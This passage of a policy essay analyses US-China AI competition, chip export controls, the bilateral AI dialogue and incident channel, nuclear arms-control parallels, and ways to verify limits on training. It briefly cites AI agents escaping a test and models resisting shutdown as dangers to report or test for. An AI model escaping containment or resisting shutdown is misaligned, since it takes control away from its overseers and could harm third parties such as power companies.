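Qian's case is persuasive for a short slowdown, since none of these advantages could quickly overcome a lead of several months. It is less persuasive for a long one, because American laboratories would stop pulling ahead and Chinese companies could use the time to get more chips.

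Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes that giving up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", brings a lasting lead, faster innovation or greater security. Rivals copy AI advances within months, he argues, and clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. If each country deregulates because of the other, both end up more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI they can't control.

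Qian and Abiri disagree about how long the American lead will last, which is as much a problem for their opponents as for them. If it lasts, as Qian thinks, the Americans have room to regulate. If it vanishes within months, as Abiri thinks, they gain very little by sacrificing safety. Advocates of racing therefore have to claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Aschenbrenner holds this view, and he could be right if AI improves itself fast enough. Abiri's point about innovation also applies better to ordinary safety rules than to pacing, which slows companies on purpose.

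A Chinese planner can make the same argument about the United States. American laboratories are ahead, their president won't slow them down, and their safety advocates want to keep China second, so any Chinese limit on training would only help the Americans. Each government can cite the other's reservations about limits as proof that its own restraint would not be matched.

### A large lead and the chip rule

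Anthropic makes the fullest case for a large American lead. It argues that democracies should write the rules for AI, and that they already have far more computing power, thanks partly to export controls, so their main task is to avoid wasting that advantage. A large lead would also let American companies slow down for longer without being overtaken. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

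The two-country example suggests, though, that a bigger lead would give the Americans less reason to bargain, even as it gave them more room to slow down. Suppose the lead gives them a three-in-four chance of finishing first. A race is then worth 1.2 × *p* to them and 0.6 × *p* to China. If they put *p* at 90 percent, they expect 1.08 from the race, which is better than mutual restraint. The LessWrong essay also finds that a country that is ahead and fairly confident of control can prefer racing to a deal. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to such an overwhelming American lead, and why anyone should assume that the Americans would still control AI that powerful.

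Washington widened its advantage again on 16 November 2026, the day *Qiushi* published its warning about an intelligence explosion. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued a rule to curb China's remote access to advanced chips just as Trump began his trip to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been getting round the ban on shipping those chips to China by training models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand.

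The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022 and score roughly 15,800 each. A company needs far more than that to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. An owner who later starts renting restricted capacity to a Chinese company needs permission for chips already installed.

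The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. But it formally scrapped an unenforced Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of advanced models' weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A month earlier, China had proposed licences for exporting its own frontier models. So the United States, which worries less in public about runaway AI than China does, was dropping a control on the spread of models while China was drafting one, though both were probably thinking mainly about competition.

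The chip controls affect China's incentive to refrain from racing in two opposite ways. They make a race less promising for China. If its chance of finishing first falls to one in four and *p* is 50 percent, China needs to be only 38 percent sure of American restraint to refrain, down from 55 percent. But if the controls would stay in place under an agreement, the agreement is worth less to China. If its value is 0.8, the required confidence rises to 75 percent. The United States could keep the first effect and avoid the second by offering to relax the controls in return for verified restraint, but Amodei's plan rules out that trade.

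The controls will also make Chinese behaviour harder to interpret. If Chinese laboratories fall further behind in 2027, the controls may have caused the delay by limiting their supply of chips, and observers could mistake it for caution by the leadership.

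## What China has accepted in negotiations

Agreements are easier to interpret than a slowdown in Chinese laboratories because they record what China has promised. Since 2023, China has discussed AI with the United States and many other countries and has endorsed several warnings about AI, but very little of this obliges China to do anything.

### From Bletchley to Lima

The table lists the main cases before 2026. "None" means that the text limits nothing, even if it was worth having.

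| Date | Text or meeting | What China did | Grade of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | United Nations talks on autonomous weapons | Proposed a ban on using fully autonomous ones | Grade 3 proposed but not agreed, for a very narrow class of weapon |
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed it | None |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Signed it | None |
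| May 2024 | Talks with the United States in Geneva | Took part | None |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement on AI safety, Seoul | Attended but didn't sign | None |
| September 2024 | "Blueprint" for military AI, Seoul | Declined to endorse it | None |
| November 2024 | Joint position with Joe Biden on nuclear weapons, Lima | Agreed to it | Grade 3, for one decision |
| July 2025 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed it | None |

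At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, China signed a declaration along with the United States and more than two dozen other governments. The declaration warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China thus endorsed a warning about loss of control ten months before it published the first edition of its own Safety Governance Framework. But the signatories promised only to study such risks and cooperate on them. Six months later, ministers meeting in Seoul agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, but China did not join the agreement. It may have disliked the thresholds, or just the fact that America's allies had written most of the text.

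The Geneva talks of May 2024 were the first official US-China meeting devoted to AI. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

On military AI, China has preferred broad principles to detailed commitments. It endorsed the call to action in The Hague but not the more practical blueprint in Seoul or a separate American declaration on responsible military use. In 2018, China proposed banning the use of autonomous weapons but not their development, and it defined them so narrowly that the ban would have covered only weapons that were impossible to stop once started. Such a weapon is a good example of loss of control, but few generals would want one, so the ban would have barely restricted armies.

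In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is grade 3, a limit matched by a rival. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither had announced any wish to let a machine make that decision, and neither gave the other a way to check compliance.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China's largest diplomatic project on AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization, doesn't depend on the United States. Xi promoted it at a Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", Dawn reported. Trump had left before the leaders' meeting, and his government had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

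On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement founding the proposed organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Arab48 also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and reports ten African founders. The organisation will be headquartered in Shanghai and aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

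KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres telling the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI. Poorer countries have good reason to want a say. But the new organisation's published aims include no limit on what AI can do, and the United States isn't a founding member, so it can't get the two countries that build most frontier AI to accept matching limits. It could still spread testing standards. China would probably write many of them, which gives Beijing a reason to support the organisation whether or not it fears losing control of AI.

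### Beijing and Washington

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the results as deals for American workers, farmers and industry. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) points out that they signed nothing on guardrails. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University was more positive and thought the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

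Former American officials told Chow that one reason to hold talks is that Washington would gain valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may worry Beijing, and a Chinese negotiator who read it would have a reason to say as little as possible.

The first session took place in the United States in September, just before Xi's state visit. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Both men also run the trade negotiations, and officials have prepared the AI talks within the same framework. As a result, the AI talks have senior leaders who already know each other, and either side can easily trade AI safety against tariffs or chips.

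At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. In public, Xi was the more cautious of the two. But his caution was never tested, because he could be confident that Trump wouldn't ask him to accept a burdensome limit.

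The two governments published nearly identical accounts of what they had agreed.

| Subject | Chinese record | American record |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

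The left-hand column comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists the dialogue seventh. The right-hand column follows the White House text in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House says both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, but the Chinese record uses "AI".

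An incident channel would be useful if American AI agents broke out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and got into a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for an attack, and Washington would need a quick and credible way to explain what had happened. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also wanted to know who would be at each end of the channel.

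玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, also asks for clear definitions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Someone close to the Chinese negotiators told the account only that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account itself suggests starting by defining a major risk and deciding which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. It also argues that a verbal agreement on reporting would not be enough. It wants rules on which incidents to report, how soon and with what information, and on what happens to a side that fails to report.

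A deadline with consequences for missing it would be the first real obligation in any of these talks. It would also be awkward for the Party, because a Chinese official would have to tell a rival about a failure at a Chinese laboratory, possibly before the Chinese public had heard of it. The demand comes from a commentator, not from Xi or his negotiators, so it is only weak evidence of what Beijing might ask for.

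### Shenzhen and after

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen nine days later. In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times, Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* came out.

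Bessent gave the American version the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the interview said that "no major military operation" should start without a person (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Under the second wording, an autonomous drone could choose its own targets once a general had approved the campaign.

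China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese record so far contains only a general aim, but if Chinese officials confirm Bessent's version, China will have extended its 2024 position from nuclear weapons to major military operations.

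Washington had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the dispute did not end the AI talks. United Daily News reported soon after the summit that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session. It is unclear whether that session took place. On 24 November, Abiri argued in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a good next subject, because if each country required the same tests and could see the other's results, the talks would finally be about limits.

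The next chance for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend, and gives the dates as 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), from a stock-market site, cites a South China Morning Post report that lists AI regulation as a topic alongside trade and Taiwan. Trade may well leave little room for AI, because several parts of the two countries' truce expire on 10 January 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

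### What China did with nuclear limits

Nuclear arms control is the best available test of how the Party treats limits on a technology it considers vital. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. China denounced the treaty as a way for the nuclear powers to protect their monopoly, and exploded its first bomb a year later. It criticised the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds into the 1980s.

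China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, when it already had hydrogen bombs and missiles that could reach the United States. The treaty lets countries that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, so China didn't have to give up any warheads. Its main new duty was to refrain from helping other countries build them. China's draft ban on exporting self-replicating AI has much the same structure.

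The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 asked for more. China carried out its last test on 29 July and signed in September. A sceptic can fairly say that it finished its homework first. But China had carried out about 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, so signing meant accepting a permanent disadvantage in test data. (Neither country has ratified the treaty.)

China therefore sometimes accepts limits before it has caught up. It seems to do so once it has enough for its own purposes. A small nuclear arsenal can be enough, because the ability to destroy a few enemy cities in retaliation usually deters an attack.

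Beijing has been much less willing to discuss the size of its nuclear arsenal, which is still growing and far smaller than America's. It held one round of nuclear talks with Washington in November 2023 and suspended them in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. It could suspend the AI talks just as easily over Taiwan or chips. But it continued those talks after the November chip rule, which suggests it sees some value in them.

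### Where AI differs

It is much harder to say how much AI would be enough to deter a rival. A second-best model may not deter the owner of the best one, especially if the best one is improving itself. By this logic, China would reject any agreement that froze the present ranking, such as Amodei's plan for pacing.

China might accept a cap set near the American frontier, however, because its labs could catch up before they had to stop. It similarly finished its nuclear tests before it signed the test ban. Washington would dislike such a cap because it would let Chinese labs catch up.

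AI also gives a government a reason for restraint that nuclear weapons never did, because an AI agent could escape from the laboratory that built it. A warhead stays in its silo until somebody launches it, so a country mostly has to fear other countries' warheads. Leaders who feared an AI escape would mainly ask Washington for help in detecting the danger. China's leaders could have signed everything they have signed so far without having that fear.

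Rules about behaviour might be easier to agree on than caps. For example, both countries could promise not to release a model that resisted shutdown in a standard test. Laboratories in either country could meet that rule, and it wouldn't determine which country was ahead. But it wouldn't cover models that companies never release.

### Letting outsiders check

Grade 4 is the hardest to accept for a state that treats so much information as secret, but China has let foreign inspectors in before. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of its civil nuclear sites. Inspectors have visited Chinese plants hundreds of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. In 2022, after refusing for years, Beijing allowed American regulators to examine the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. American exchanges would otherwise have expelled those companies.

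So the Party can tolerate inspection when the secrets are minor or the consequences of refusing are too serious. Inspection of a leading AI laboratory would be harder to accept, because the laboratory's most valuable secret is a file that a visitor could copy. The table shows what the main methods would require.

| Method | What it could establish | What Beijing would have to reveal | How a country could cheat |
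|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Which chips are running, and perhaps what they are training | Sites that may also serve the military or the security services | Train at an undeclared site |
| Chip reporting | How much computing power the country has | Output of its own chip factories, and any smuggled American chips | Leave chips off the list |
| Independent auditors in companies | What a model can do and how it behaves in tests | Unreleased models, training data and censorship methods | Show the auditors a weaker model |

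If China declared every advanced chip it owned, the list would include any that its companies had obtained in breach of American export controls, and Washington could use it to find the smugglers. China might therefore have no reason to make an honest declaration unless the United States first offered an amnesty or loosened its controls.

Each country would have reason to distrust auditors employed by the other. The United States would be unlikely to trust a report from a Chinese auditor who answers to the Party. A foreign auditor in China would have to work under the country's broad espionage laws, and might learn things about Chinese censorship that the Party would rather hide. American companies would not welcome a Chinese official into a laboratory whose models Washington is trying to keep from China.

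### How a strict treaty would fare

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, gives an idea of how much China would have to change. It starts with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. National regulators would license training runs according to the computing power they use. These regulators would be independent of politicians and could shut down a run, prosecute individuals, or dissolve a company and auction its assets.

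No Chinese regulator is independent in this sense. The leadership can quickly make a regulator strict, as it did with Ant Group, or just as easily tell it to ignore violations. Local officials are another weak point, because their careers depend on growth and they often protect successful companies as regional champions. During the clean-air campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors, until the central government sent its own inspection teams.

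Companies could cheat without help from officials. A laboratory might buy chips on the grey market, train several models just below the licensing threshold and merge them into a much stronger one. The company's compliance staff would be unlikely to stop it, since internal oversight in Chinese technology companies is generally weak. This could happen in other countries too, but a journalist, a court or a former employee there might be more likely to expose it.

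China's system has some advantages for enforcement. Central inspectors can bypass local officials, and the Party committees already inside many technology companies could watch for illegal training runs if the leadership ordered them to. Independent regulators may not be essential, since China's civil nuclear regulators belong to Party-led ministries yet work reasonably well with international inspectors. A treaty could require competent regulators and access for inspectors instead of regulators' independence from the Party, which China won't grant.

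None of this would help if the leadership itself decided to break the treaty. The temptation would grow as China learned to make its own advanced chips, because sanctions would then hurt it less. Democracies leave treaties too. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

One answer to the problem of secrecy is to monitor chips and electricity from the outside instead of inspecting the models. China's draft export rules use a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a run of that size would take roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts. A meter could record that load without anyone having to read code or see the model's answers about the Party.

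This is much less intrusive than an auditor in the laboratory, and probably the form of grade 4 that China would find easiest to accept. But a meter can't show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A company could also spread the work over ten sites that draw 4 megawatts each. As training methods improve, the threshold would have to fall and monitoring would have to cover many more buildings. Metering therefore suits a temporary pause in the largest training runs better than a permanent ban.

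### The highest grade so far

The 2024 position on nuclear weapons is the only grade 3 limit that China has definitely agreed to with a rival. It covers one military decision and includes no way to check compliance. The 2018 ban on autonomous weapons was only a proposal. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, would also be a grade 3 limit and considerably broader, but China hasn't confirmed his account. China has accepted no international limit on training or releasing frontier models, and it has accepted nothing on AI at grade 4.

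The United States has not offered such a limit either, so China hasn't had to refuse one. Progress is most likely on the incident channel. Reporting an escaped model wouldn't limit what anyone builds, but if China promised to report one by a fixed deadline, the Party would have to give up some secrecy to reduce the danger of losing control.
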